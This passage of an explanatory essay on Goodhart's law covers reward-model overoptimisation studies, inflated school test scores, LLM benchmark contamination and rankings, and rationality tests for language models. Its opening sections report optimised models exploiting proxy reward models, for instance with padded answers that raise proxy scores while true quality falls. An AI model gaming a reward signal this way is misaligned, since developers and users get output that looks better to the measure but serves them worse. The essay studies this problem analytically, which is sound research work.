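
*R* = *d*(*α* − *βd*),

where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the optimised model's answers have moved from the original model's. The constants *α* and *β* depend on the reward model. The gain is largest when *d* = *α*/2*β* and has disappeared completely at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of *n* up to 1,000, and it went on to predict the results up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning they found a similar formula, *R* = *d*(*α* − *β* log *d*), which falls more slowly after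 its peak.

Larger reward models, and those trained on more comparisons, held up better under optimisation. Training on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons gave almost no improvement. Making the language model itself larger did not make the problem noticeably worse, although the researchers tried only two sizes.

Gao and colleagues also connected these results to the four types of Goodhart's law. In the simple regressional model, a higher proxy score always implies a higher expected true score, so the regressional type alone can't explain why the gold score fell. They attributed the fall mainly to the extremal type. If longer answers are usually better in the training data, a reward model may learn that longer is always better, and optimisation then produces answers far longer than any in that data. They did not expect to see the adversarial type, because their models weren't capable enough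 to manipulate the reward model deliberately.

The gold model was itself a stand-in for people. A real developer faces a second gap, which the experiment couldn't measure, between the answers people mark as better and the answers that serve those people's purposes.

Later work found the same pattern in methods that skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on human preferences. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fits these methods too, with GPT-4's judgments of the answers in place of the gold score.

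Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far more data can postpone the decline. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-*n* reached with each proxy. The best achievable gain grew roughly with √(log *M*), where *M* is the number of comparisons. If the gain is proportional to √(log *M*), going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 increases it by only about a quarter. Growth with log *M* fitted some of the results almost as well, but growth proportional to *M* did not fit at all.

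Aouad and colleagues also derived an upper limit from a simplified model, in which the quality of answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation *σ*. The gain can't exceed

*σ*√(2 min{*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)}),

where *K* is the permitted KL divergence and *p* is the fraction of possible answers that are relevant to a given question. Once *K* passes the logarithm, moving the model further can't raise the limit, because the comparisons don't contain enough information to identify better answers. The same reasoning applies to any test. A short test may be good enough to find the better half of the candidates, but it contains too little information to find the best one in a million.

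Kwa and colleagues looked at the scores that two open reward models gave to tens of thousands of texts, and searched for texts with unusually high scores. One set of results was ambiguous, but overall the scores were consistent with light tails. This is only partly reassuring, because the theorem that light tails are safe also requires the error to be independent of quality, and Kwa and colleagues doubt that it is in practice. The error from padded answers, for example, is not independent of quality.

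Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, draw a much more pessimistic conclusion. They argue that nobody can write down exactly what people want from a general-purpose AI system, so nobody can measure the tails of the error or find in advance the point where optimisation starts to do harm. They consider harm a plausible default and call for a limit on how strongly developers optimise such systems. Their argument that this point is hard to find is stronger than their argument that harm is a plausible default, because the latter depends on tails they say nobody can measure. Developers can collect fresh human judgments during training and stop when these become less favourable, though this only helps if the people judging can still tell good answers from bad.

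### Rewarded and unrewarded tests in schools

Schools provide the best evidence of how Goodhart's law affects tests of people. In the 1990s several American states began to reward or punish schools according to pupils' scores on state tests. Pupils in those states also took the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test with no such consequences. If pupils had become better readers, their scores should have risen on both tests.

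The education researcher Daniel Koretz told Education Week (2008) that Kentucky's fourth-grade reading scores rose sharply on the state's own test between 1992 and 1994 but fell slightly on the national NAEP test. He called the gains on the state test "bogus".

Texas was a more famous case. Its pupils had to pass the Texas Assessment of Academic Skills (TAAS) to graduate from high school, and the scores also affected how teachers and principals were evaluated and sometimes what they were paid. TAAS scores rose so quickly that people spoke of a "Texas miracle". *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared the gains between 1994 and 1998 with changes on NAEP. Fourth-graders in Texas had improved at maths on NAEP by significantly more than fourth-graders nationally, but by less than they had on TAAS. Eighth-graders had no such advantage over the rest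 of the country. The gap between the scores of white pupils and pupils of colour was shrinking fast on TAAS, but on NAEP it was larger and growing slightly.

TAAS was easy to prepare for because Texas published the questions after each test, and the next year's questions were very similar in form and content. Teachers gave the test to their own pupils, and many schools spent a lot of class time on TAAS practice. NAEP used trained administrators and several types of question, and each pupil answered only a sample of a much larger pool of questions.

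Klein and colleagues considered other explanations. Pupils may not try as hard on a test with no consequences, but that should have been equally true in 1994 and 1998, so it can't easily explain why the gains differed. The two tests also covered somewhat different material, and a school that taught more of what was on TAAS might have produced real learning that NAEP didn't measure. Schools that hold back weak pupils can raise the average score in a grade without teaching anyone more, but this should raise the average on both tests.

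Another team at RAND, the research organisation where Klein and colleagues worked, had recently praised Texas for its progress on NAEP. That team's report compared states after adjusting for their pupils' backgrounds, while Klein and colleagues asked whether the gains on TAAS also appeared on NAEP. The two reports gave different impressions of how well Texas was doing, and Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* presents them as being in direct conflict, but Texas schools could have been better than average and still have had inflated TAAS scores.

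Phelps argues in *Source of Lake Wobegon* that there is little evidence that high stakes cause score inflation. He points out that researchers rely heavily on a 1991 quasi-experiment that named neither the school district nor the tests, and he criticises them for discounting deliberate cheating by educators. His point about cheating is a reasonable objection to blaming coaching in particular, because comparing two tests can't show whether teachers drilled their pupils or changed the pupils' answers. But in either case the score has risen by more than the skill, so both explanations are consistent with Campbell's law.

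Specialists in educational testing now generally treat score inflation as a normal risk. In *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education*, a chapter in a standard handbook, Ho and Polikoff (2025) list it among the common side effects of holding schools accountable for test scores, along with cheating and a narrower curriculum. They also accept Koretz's argument that low-stakes evidence of a test's validity isn't enough to justify using it for accountability. This is a problem for tests such as the Cognitive Reflection Test, because the evidence for them comes mostly from low-stakes studies.

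### When a target stays a good measure

A target does no damage if the only way to raise the score is to acquire the skill. *Learned helplessness about "teaching to the test"*, a post on LessWrong, illustrates this with the multiplication table up to 10 × 10. If the official test always asks for 5 × 5 and 7 × 8, teachers who want good results will make pupils memorise those two answers and skip the rest. If the questions are chosen at random from all one hundred, the best way to prepare pupils is to teach them the whole table, which is what everyone wanted them to learn.

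Choosing problems purely at random would make some years' tests much easier than others, so the post suggests sorting the problems by difficulty and drawing a fixed number from each group, such as one trivial, one easy, two medium and two hard. If the tests left out trivial problems, teachers would notice and stop teaching pupils to multiply by one.

Sound reasoning is harder to test in this way, since nobody can list every problem that calls for it. The examiner can still make memorised answers less useful. The right answer to the earlier question about a positive test for a rare disease was just under 2%, and someone who has memorised "2%" will pass if the question never changes. If the examiner varies the disease rate, the accuracy of the test and the story, candidates have to learn at least a method. If some questions are about witnesses or faulty machines, and others don't require the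 base rate at all, they also have to learn when to use it. Each change makes the skill harder to fake, and once faking it takes more effort than learning it, even a candidate who cares only about the score has a reason to learn it.

Readers of the post raised several objections. One was that testing some skills, such as conversational Spanish, takes a lot of time because a skilled examiner has to sit with each pupil. Another reader argued that every standardised test partly measures test-taking skill, since tutors can raise scores without teaching the subject. A third had gained about 200 points on the SAT by studying, and found no trick that worked except on the vocabulary section, which drew on a short list of words. But this reader had mainly improved from about 90% to 97% on maths questions they already found easy, and doubted that they had become meaningfully better at maths. So even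 when a score rises through real improvement, it can exaggerate how much someone has improved.

The examiner also has to want an honest result. The writer of the post once organised a university's entrance exams, which took several days. Every year, people copied the questions on the first day and sold the answers to later candidates. The writer made four versions of the exam for each day, with questions drawn at random from a larger pool and the answer options shuffled, so that a stolen list of letters was useless. The staff who marked the papers said the new system was less work. The university still dropped it the following year, and the writer suspects that senior employees had been selling the answers.

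## Do higher benchmark scores mean that language models reason better?

Language models' benchmark scores can rise by more than their skill, just as pupils' test scores can. Critics of AI benchmarks make three claims that people often confuse. The first is that the scores are inflated, so a model that gets 90% on a test would do worse on equally hard questions it had never seen. The second is that the rankings are wrong, so the top-ranked model isn't the best. The third is that the models don't reason and only reproduce patterns from their training data.

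Critics may claim that benchmark scores are inflated, that models are ranked wrongly, or that models do not reason at all, but evidence for one of these claims can be weak evidence for the others. If every model gains 8 points from having seen the questions, the scores are inflated but the ranking is still right. If only one model has seen them, the ranking may be wrong, but that model may still be able to reason. There is good evidence that many scores are inflated, but the evidence on rankings is mixed. The claim that models do not reason at all looks untenable for the best models of 2026, although models can still reason badly.

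### Contamination and GSM1k

Contamination is the presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. It is hard to avoid because developers train models on text from the web, where most benchmarks also appear. Developers often remove passages that share long runs of words with a known benchmark, but this can miss paraphrases.

Suppose a model would get a fraction *a* of the questions right without help, and has memorised the answers to a random fraction *c* of them. Its score is then

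*a* + *c*(1 − *a*).

If a model would score 80% without memorising any answers, memorising a tenth of them raises its score to only 82%, and it would have to memorise 40% of them to gain 8 points. A model that would score 95% without memorising can't gain more than 5 points, however much it memorises.

GSM8K, which OpenAI released in 2021, contains about 8,500 arithmetic word problems for schoolchildren. By mid-2024 the best models scored over 95% on it. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang, Da and colleagues paid people to write 1,205 new problems in the same style, without help from any language model. They called the new set GSM1k and kept it private.

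The comparison is fair only if the new problems are no harder than the old ones. When annotators tried to spot the one GSM1k problem in a group of five, they succeeded 22% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems or 4.1 old ones. Two early models whose training data predated GSM8K also did about equally well on both sets.

Some later models did up to 8% worse on the new problems. With more than 1,000 questions in each test, luck would rarely produce a gap of more than about 3 points. The gap appeared at almost every size in the Phi and Mistral families, but the leading models of the time showed little or none. Their developers may have filtered the training data more carefully, but Zhang and colleagues lean towards the explanation that stronger models could solve the problems whether or not they had seen them. Mistral Large supports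 this explanation, because it was the only Mistral model without a gap and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for just one of its models.

Memorisation explained only part of the gap. Models that gave a higher probability to the exact text of GSM8K tended to have larger gaps, but there were clear exceptions. Developers can also fit a model to a benchmark without training on its questions, for example by building several versions and keeping the one with the best GSM8K score.

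GSM1k is also evidence against the claim that language models don't reason at all. Phi-2, a small model whose score fell by 6%, still solved more than half of the new problems, and it can't have memorised their answers.

Writing a new test is expensive, so researchers have looked for cheaper ways to detect contamination. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, describe a method in which Deng and colleagues hid a wrong option in a multiple-choice question and asked the model to supply it. Some commercial models could guess the missing option. This is difficult to explain unless they had seen the question, because reasoning well doesn't reveal which wrong answers an examiner chose. But a review of 55 studies found no detection method that works consistently, so failing to detect contamination doesn't prove that a model's training data was free of it.

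### Why OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench measures whether AI systems can fix real problems that users have reported in open-source Python programs. A fix counts as correct if the changed code passes the project's own tests. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 problems that people checked for quality. AI developers routinely quoted their scores on it when they released models, and the top scores reached about 80%.

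In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting results on the benchmark. According to Landgrebe and Smith, OpenAI had audited 138 problems that a strong model couldn't solve consistently, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models from several developers could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory.

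Memorised solutions raise the score, while bad tests lower it. About 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, are flawed, so a programmer who failed all of these and solved the rest would score 84%. The true limit may be higher, because some flawed problems are probably still solvable. Near that limit, a model can improve its score mainly by remembering or guessing what a faulty test requires, so a rise from 80% to 85% may be weaker evidence of skill than a rise from 40% to 45%.

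A newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, includes private code that models are much less likely to have seen in training. Leading models scored about 23% on it at its release, while comparable models scored over 70% on SWE-bench Verified. Contamination may explain part of this gap, but the new tasks are also longer and harder by design, so nobody can tell from these figures how much of it is due to contamination.

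### Changing the wording and the numbers

If a model has only memorised a question, it should do worse when the question is changed slightly. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and made 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. They tested 25 models on the resulting 50 sets. Most did worse on the new versions than on the originals, and the same model's score varied a lot from set to set. Gemma2-9B's best and worst scores were more than 12 points apart. The researchers suggested that language models aren't capable of genuine logical reasoning and instead try to replicate steps from their training data.

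The variation between sets is weak evidence for this. A model that has an 80% chance of getting each question right, independently of the others, will typically score about 89% on the best of 50 such sets and 71% on the worst. Any pupil who sometimes makes mistakes will also do better on some tests than on others, though Mirzadeh and colleagues didn't expect the scores of a pupil with real understanding to vary so much when only the names changed.

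Luck is a less likely explanation for the lower average because so many models did worse, but it remains possible because they all took the same 100 original questions. If those happened to be slightly easier than the new versions, nearly every model would do worse on the new ones. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, found that the new versions contained larger numbers, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had tried to avoid this. They retested 20 of the models, all open, and only eight showed a statistically significant change. Allowing for the larger numbers removed about half of these effects. Some of the other 12 models may still have a real weakness that 100 original questions are too few to reveal.

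GSM-Symbolic tested whether models could ignore an irrelevant clause in a maths question. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. How many kiwis does he have? The answer is 190, because the size of the kiwis doesn't affect the count. Two models, including OpenAI's o1-mini, subtracted the five and answered 185. All the models did worse on questions like this, and the accuracy of one small model, Phi-3-mini, fell by more than 65%. For some models, eight worked examples of the same question without the extra clause made almost no difference.

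The kiwi question has a tempting wrong answer, like the bat-and-ball question, which most undergraduates get wrong. Few people would conclude from this that undergraduates can't reason. An extra clause can also be ambiguous. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a LessWrong post, describes a March 2026 rerun of the experiment on three models, including Claude Opus 4.6. The large drop recurred, but shrank drastically once the author removed questions in which the clause might reasonably affect the answer. Many of the failures may therefore have been false fails. This depends on whether the author chose the questions fairly, since removing those the models got wrong would shrink the drop even if they weren't ambiguous.

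In *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, Qu and Gomes (2026) examined the internal processing of an older open model, Llama-3.3-70B, as it solved such problems. A language model processes text through a series of layers, and this one has 80. Qu and Gomes trained simple classifiers to read information from each layer. By layer 22, the classifiers could no longer identify the names and objects in the story, but they could still identify the arithmetic operations it called for. The numbers appeared at layer 40, and the final answer emerged between that layer and the last. Further experiments placed the planning of the calculation between layers 22 and 36.

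An irrelevant clause disrupted the planning stage. A small group of the model's components counteracted the wrong plan, and strengthening them corrected about half of the failures. This suggests that the model had a procedure for solving problems, but that irrelevant text could disrupt it.

Rewording still lowers some scores. *MathRobust-LV* (2025) tested 34 models on high-school mathematics problems with changed names and contexts but the same numbers and answers. Smaller models' scores fell by 9% to 11%, and stronger models also did measurably worse. This matters to a school that wants an AI tutor, because teachers phrase the same problem in many ways.

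### "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025 Shojaee and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which used puzzles instead of school mathematics. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so seven disks need 127 moves and ten need 1,023. The researchers could therefore make the puzzle much longer by adding disks, without changing its rules.

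"The Illusion of Thinking" tested models that write a long chain of thought before answering, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. These models did well on small puzzles, but their accuracy collapsed to zero beyond a certain puzzle size. Close to that size, they also began to write shorter chains of thought, although they had room for more. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi didn't prevent the collapse.

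The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, came out the same month. Alex Lawsen wrote it with Claude Opus, which he listed as an author. The paper pointed out that some of the puzzles about ferrying people across a river had no solution, so the researchers had marked models wrong for failing to solve them. It also argued that the full list of moves for a large Tower of Hanoi puzzle wouldn't fit within the models' output limit. When Lawsen asked for a program that would print the moves instead, the models did well.

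The objection about the impossible puzzles is clearly right. The objection about output limits explains only the failures on the largest towers. At roughly ten tokens per move, a ten-disk solution needs about 10,000 tokens, well within the limit of 64,000, yet accuracy had already collapsed at that size. The program is also weak evidence of reasoning, because many programming textbooks contain solutions to the Tower of Hanoi.

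The scoring matters more, because a single wrong move anywhere in the list counted as a failure. A model that gets each move right 99.5% of the time will solve the seven-disk puzzle 53% of the time and the ten-disk puzzle 0.6% of the time. Its accuracy on each move is the same in both puzzles, but on a graph the drop looks like a sudden loss of ability.

One finding doesn't fit this explanation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi, but went wrong after a few in a river-crossing puzzle with a much shorter solution. The web has many more worked examples of the first puzzle than of large versions of the second, so the model probably relied partly on familiarity. This is a fault in the reasoning of a model from early 2025, but it doesn't mean that the model wasn't reasoning, since people also do better on puzzles they know.

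### Unfamiliar programming languages

Sharma and Chopra (2026) tested the effect of familiarity more directly in *EsoLang-Bench*. They asked models to solve 80 short programming problems, such as adding two numbers or counting primes, in five languages invented largely for fun. Brainfuck has only eight commands. In Whitespace, only spaces, tabs and line breaks mean anything, and a program in Shakespeare reads like the script of a play. Depending on the language, the code-sharing site GitHub has from 340 to more than 60,000 times as many projects labelled "Python", and there is little commercial reason to train a model on any of the five.

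The top models solved all 80 problems in Python and JavaScript. In the unfamiliar languages they scored between 0% and 11%, even though the prompt included documentation for the language. Giving them three solved examples, or eight attempts at each problem, hardly helped. No model solved any problem in Whitespace. These results could be read as evidence that the models had learned Python but not how to program in general.

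In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (June 2026), Sharma, Thorat and Chopra gave models the same problems in four of the languages, but with the tools a programmer would normally have. The models could save files, run their code any number of times, and submit up to three answers per problem. GPT-5.4 solved 99.7% of the problems, and its score in Whitespace rose from 0% to 100%.

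The best models often avoided writing the strange languages by hand. They used metaprogramming, writing Python programs that produced the Brainfuck code. On one problem, Claude Opus 4.6 submitted a handwritten Brainfuck program of 1,884 bytes, which failed. It then wrote a Python program that generated a 24,500-byte Brainfuck program, which passed every test. The instructions hadn't suggested this method. When Sharma and colleagues banned it, GPT-5.4's Brainfuck score fell from 79 problems out of 80 to 29, and Opus 4.6's fell from 64 to 27.

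The models had to work out how Brainfuck behaves in order to write a generator that produced correct code, even though they used Python to avoid writing Brainfuck directly. Even without metaprogramming, GPT-5.4 solved 36% of the Brainfuck problems, compared with 6% at best in the earlier experiment. The earlier experiment had therefore greatly underestimated what the models could do, much as a test that relies on a baby's hands underestimates what the baby knows about gravity.

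Tools alone weren't enough, since Kimi K2.5 had the same ones and averaged 11%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved only 12 of the 80 Brainfuck problems, and a written description of the better models' strategy didn't help it at all. But with a small library of helper code, it solved 64.

### Do benchmarks rank models correctly?

The classic evidence for rankings is the rebuilt ImageNet test from the first section, where scores fell but the order of the models barely changed. Models that did better on the old pictures led by an even larger margin on the new ones. If researchers had merely been fitting their models to the old test, their improvements should have shrunk on the new one. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder.

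Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, builds on results like this in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*. He accepts the usual complaints about benchmarks, including that they encourage gaming and give a distorted picture of what models can do. Statisticians advise keeping test data locked away, yet researchers put theirs online and competed on it for years. Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" because the field made enormous progress by using them despite this advice.

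Hardt's explanation is that rankings carry over from one dataset to another even though scores don't. Models that do better on ImageNet generally do better on other image datasets. Researchers also built ImageNot, a dataset the same size as ImageNet but otherwise as different as they could make it. When they trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. This is a good reason to trust a benchmark for choosing between designs, but it doesn't show that a model with 90% accuracy on one will be right 90% of the time elsewhere. Hardt also admits that the success of benchmarks was observed in hindsight, which by itself isn't enough to predict when they will work.

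Rankings are less dependable for language models than for the ImageNet models, which all learned from the same training pictures. Each developer of language models chooses its own training data and often keeps it secret, so a weaker model can come out ahead because its training prepared it better for the test. Developers may also get more attempts than their rivals. Landgrebe and Smith cite a study which found that some companies had privately tested many versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two answers, and published only the best result. If the scores of 20 equally good versions differ only by luck, the highest will typically be almost two standard deviations above their average.

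The study of coding agents by Sharma and colleagues shows how much the choice of benchmark can matter.

| Agent | SWE-bench Verified | Four unfamiliar languages, with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.6% | 86.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79.2% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (highest effort) | 78.2% | 99.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 76.8% | 11.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73.3% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73.0% | 32.5% |

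The same three agents are in the top half on both tests, but the order within each half differs. The top three are only 1.4 points apart on SWE-bench Verified, less than the standard error of a single score, so their order there means very little. More surprisingly, Kimi K2.5 is less than 3 points behind the leader on SWE-bench Verified but more than 75 points behind Opus 4.6 on the unfamiliar languages. A company that uses a private programming language would learn much more from the second column.

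In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025) tested whether unequal preparation causes such disagreements, using 61 models and 24 benchmarks. Before each test, they gave every model the same extra training on that benchmark's practice questions, then scored it on separate questions. The extra training was meant to remove any advantage a model had from earlier practice.

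They measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's *τ*, which is the share of pairs of models that two benchmarks put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Without the extra training, the average *τ* was 0.52, so two benchmarks put 76% of pairs in the same order on average. With it, the average *τ* rose to 0.76, or 88% of pairs. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairings of benchmarks. Between two mathematics benchmarks, *τ* rose from 0.55 to 0.84.

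This suggests that much of the disagreement came from differences in preparation. But the models had between 70 million and 14 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), so part of the agreement reflects that bigger models are better at almost everything. The method also ranks models by how good they could become with training, whereas someone who wants to use a model as it is needs to know how good it is now. It is hard to apply to the leading closed models, because their developers rarely let outsiders retrain them freely. Finally, benchmarks can agree because they all reward something other than sound reasoning, such as general knowledge.

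### Can a fixed test show that a model will adapt?

Landgrebe and Smith object to benchmarks on more general grounds. A static benchmark is a fixed sample from a fixed pool of questions, and they argue that no score on it can show that a model will do well when conditions change. Real environments change all the time, and Landgrebe and Smith define intelligence as the ability to respond adequately to such changes without preparation.

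The point about fixed samples is correct and applies equally to people. A bar exam can't prove that a lawyer will cope with a law that parliament hasn't passed yet. Examiners therefore test candidates on material that is new to them and look at what earlier candidates went on to do. Landgrebe and Smith say that flawed benchmarks weaken the case for general intelligence in machines but don't prove that it is impossible, which they try to show on other grounds.

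But they also predict that machines will fail if examiners keep renewing their tests with material from outside the training data, and they cite *The Illusion of Thinking* as an early sign. GSM1k was a small test of this prediction, and even the most overfit models solved some of its problems. The unfamiliar languages were a harder test. The hardest is a question that nobody has answered, because no training set can contain the answer.

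AI systems have begun to answer such questions. Sharma and Chopra cite a January 2026 study in which Feng and colleagues used Google's Gemini on 700 conjectures listed as open in a database of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The system gave solutions to 13 of them. Eight were already in the published literature, where a model could have seen them in training, but the other five appeared to be new.

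Mirzadeh and colleagues define logical reasoning as using logical steps to reach a novel goal, and stress novelty because it separates reasoning from memorisation. By that definition, the system reasoned if the five solutions are new. It may have combined known techniques, but human mathematicians do that too.

A solved problem is much weaker evidence of how reliably a system reasons. The 687 conjectures that the system didn't settle are also evidence, but announcements of solved problems usually omit such cases. If each attempt at a proof has a 1% chance of success and a program can recognise a correct one, 500 independent attempts will find at least one correct proof more than 99% of the time. That proof is as good as any other, but someone who asked the system a single question and couldn't check the answer would usually get a wrong one.

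## Do rationality tests made for people work on language models?

In August 2026 a team of mathematicians and computer scientists asked the language model ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra for 100 unsolved conjectures in geometric analysis, each of which it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026, *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*). The team removed conjectures that were already settled or had no clear answer, which left 87. The model solved nine of these, although the probabilities it had given implied that it would solve about 54.

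The model settled nine open conjectures, which is impressive, but its forecasts of its own success were poor. Their Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by saying 50% every time. The forecasts were more useful for ranking the problems. The model solved four of the 17 problems it had rated at 75% or more, and only five of the other 70. The request for 100 problems may have inflated some of the estimates, because a model that thought only 20 qualified would have had to add weaker candidates, and 42 of the 87 estimates were between 50% and 59%. But the model was also overconfident at higher estimates, solving only three of the eight problems it had put between 80% and 89%.

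A capability evaluation measures whether a system completes a task, while a rationality evaluation measures whether its beliefs are consistent with each other, follow the evidence and guide its choices. "Beliefs" here can mean just the probabilities and preferences the model states, whatever goes on inside it.

### Giving models the classic puzzles

The easiest way to test a model's rationality is to reuse the puzzles that psychologists wrote for people. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025) does this with Wason's card selection task, the conjunction fallacy, framing effects and many others, and scores a model lower the more it shows the human biases. Its prompt for Wason's task includes "Please act like a participant in this survey." Most human participants choose the wrong cards, so a model could fail the task because it followed this instruction.

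*The Bias is in the Details* (2025) tested 45 models for eight biases, using more than 2.8 million responses. Larger models showed up to 39.5% less bias, and more specific prompts reduced it by up to 14.9%. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) gave classic cognitive tests to the latest commercial models and did not find the errors that earlier studies had reported.

Better reasoning would explain this, but so would training on more text about the puzzles. Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis raised this problem in *How Not to Test GPT-3* (Communications of the ACM, 2023). A study had given GPT-3 a well-known test for young children, in which someone moves an object while its owner is away and the child has to say where the owner will look for it. GPT-3 did well, but scientific articles had cited the two classic papers on this test more than 11,000 times, and at least seven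 Wikipedia articles discussed it. When the object was a bookmark instead of a toy, GPT-3 answered incorrectly. Psychologists have good reason to reuse a standard puzzle with three-year-olds, who haven't read the papers, but a famous puzzle is an especially poor choice for a language model, which may have been trained on text about it.

One remedy is to write a new puzzle with the same structure. The question might be about Marek, a retired sailor who ties knots for a hobby, instead of Linda. Is it more likely that Marek lives in a flat, or that he lives in a flat and owns a boat? A model that has learned the conjunction rule should do as well on this puzzle as on the original.

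Another remedy is to keep the familiar wording but change the answer. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) adds to Linda's description that she is active in the feminist movement, then asks whether she is more probably a bank teller or active in the feminist movement. The description now states the answer, but a model that has learned to answer "bank teller" whenever Linda appears will get it wrong. The researchers call such puzzles "unpuzzles" and found that parts of the familiar puzzle appeared in models' solutions, sometimes even when the final answer was right. Marking only the answers would therefore have missed some of these cases.

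*The Riddle Riddle* (2026) measured memory directly by giving nine models the first 40% of the words of well-known riddles and asking them to continue word for word. Models that could recite more riddles also solved more, with a rank correlation of 0.88, which the researchers took as a sign of retrieval rather than reasoning. The correlation alone doesn't show this, because a stronger model might both remember more and reason better. The gap in accuracy between genuine and altered riddles is better evidence, because better reasoning should help with both.

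Altered puzzles can mislead anyone who knows the original, so a failure may show careless reading rather than an inability to reason. New puzzles with the same structure avoid this problem, at least until they are published.

### The same mistake with a different cause

*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) used 30 bias tasks to compare models that reason at length with similar models that don't. In all four model families, the reasoning models were slightly more biased, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. On average, every model's errors went in the opposite direction from the typical human mistake, except on the anchoring tasks. Perhaps their training data included so much about human biases that they overcorrected. A test that looked only for the human mistake would pass a model that gives too much weight to a base rate, even though that is no more rational than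 ignoring it.

A model can also make the same mistake as people for a different reason. In Wason's task, people usually choose A and 3 to test the rule that a card with an A has a 3 on the other side. They may be looking for cases that would confirm the rule (confirmation bias), or just picking the cards it mentions (matching bias). A rule containing "not" separates these explanations. If a card with an A must *not* have a 3 on the other side, someone looking for confirmation will choose A and 7, while someone matching words will still choose A and 3. A and 3 is the right answer to this version, so the matcher gets it right by the same bad method.

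*Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' errors on Wason's task fitted matching bias better than confirmation bias. It also found that performance depended on the subject of the rule, as it does for people, but did not establish the cause. Psychologists often explain human biases by limited attention or a wish to save effort. A language model might make the same errors because its training text contains them, or because certain words often occur together.

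A human-like error doesn't show that a model can't reason. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two", even though they know it was Noah. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) discusses this illusion in both people and language models. It argues that such biases may be a sign of something like associative reasoning, but don't show that either lacks other kinds of reasoning.

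### Tests that need no answer key

A tester can avoid famous puzzles by checking a model's answers against each other. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.7 for rain tomorrow and, in a separate conversation, 0.5 for no rain. If it bets with these numbers as fair prices, it will pay 70p for a ticket worth £1 if it rains, and 50p for a ticket worth £1 if it doesn't. A bookmaker who sells it both tickets collects £1.20 and pays out £1, so the model loses 20p whether or not it rains.

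| | Ticket for rain | Ticket for no rain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| It rains | +30p | −50p | −20p |
| It stays dry | −70p | +50p | −20p |

The model has paid £1.20 for tickets that will certainly bring in £1. If its probabilities had been 0.4 and 0.5, the bookmaker could have bought both tickets from it for 90p and collected £1.

A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of probabilities allows a Dutch book exactly when no single probability distribution could contain them all. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) use this theorem to measure incoherence as the largest profit a bookmaker could guarantee per pound of stakes. In this example, the profit is 10p per pound, because the two tickets have a face value of £2. The measure also equals the distance to the nearest coherent answer, 0.6 and 0.4,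 which would change each of the model's numbers by 0.1.

A good forecaster can still give slightly inconsistent probabilities. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) describes a hypothetical forecaster that runs a good simulation of the world several times and reports how often an event occurs. With 100 runs for each question, its probabilities of rain and of no rain would typically add up to about 7 percentage points more or less than 100%. A 20-point gap would therefore be suspicious, but it would be unremarkable with ten runs for each question.

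A tester can check preferences in a similar way. Suppose a model prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea. If it has tea, it will pay £1 to swap it for juice, another £1 to swap the juice for coffee, and a third £1 to get the tea back. A few choices prove little, because a model that chose at random between each pair would avoid such a cycle three times out of four. The tester therefore needs many sets of options, and has to repeat the questions to tell whether a cycle is stable or comes from answers that vary.

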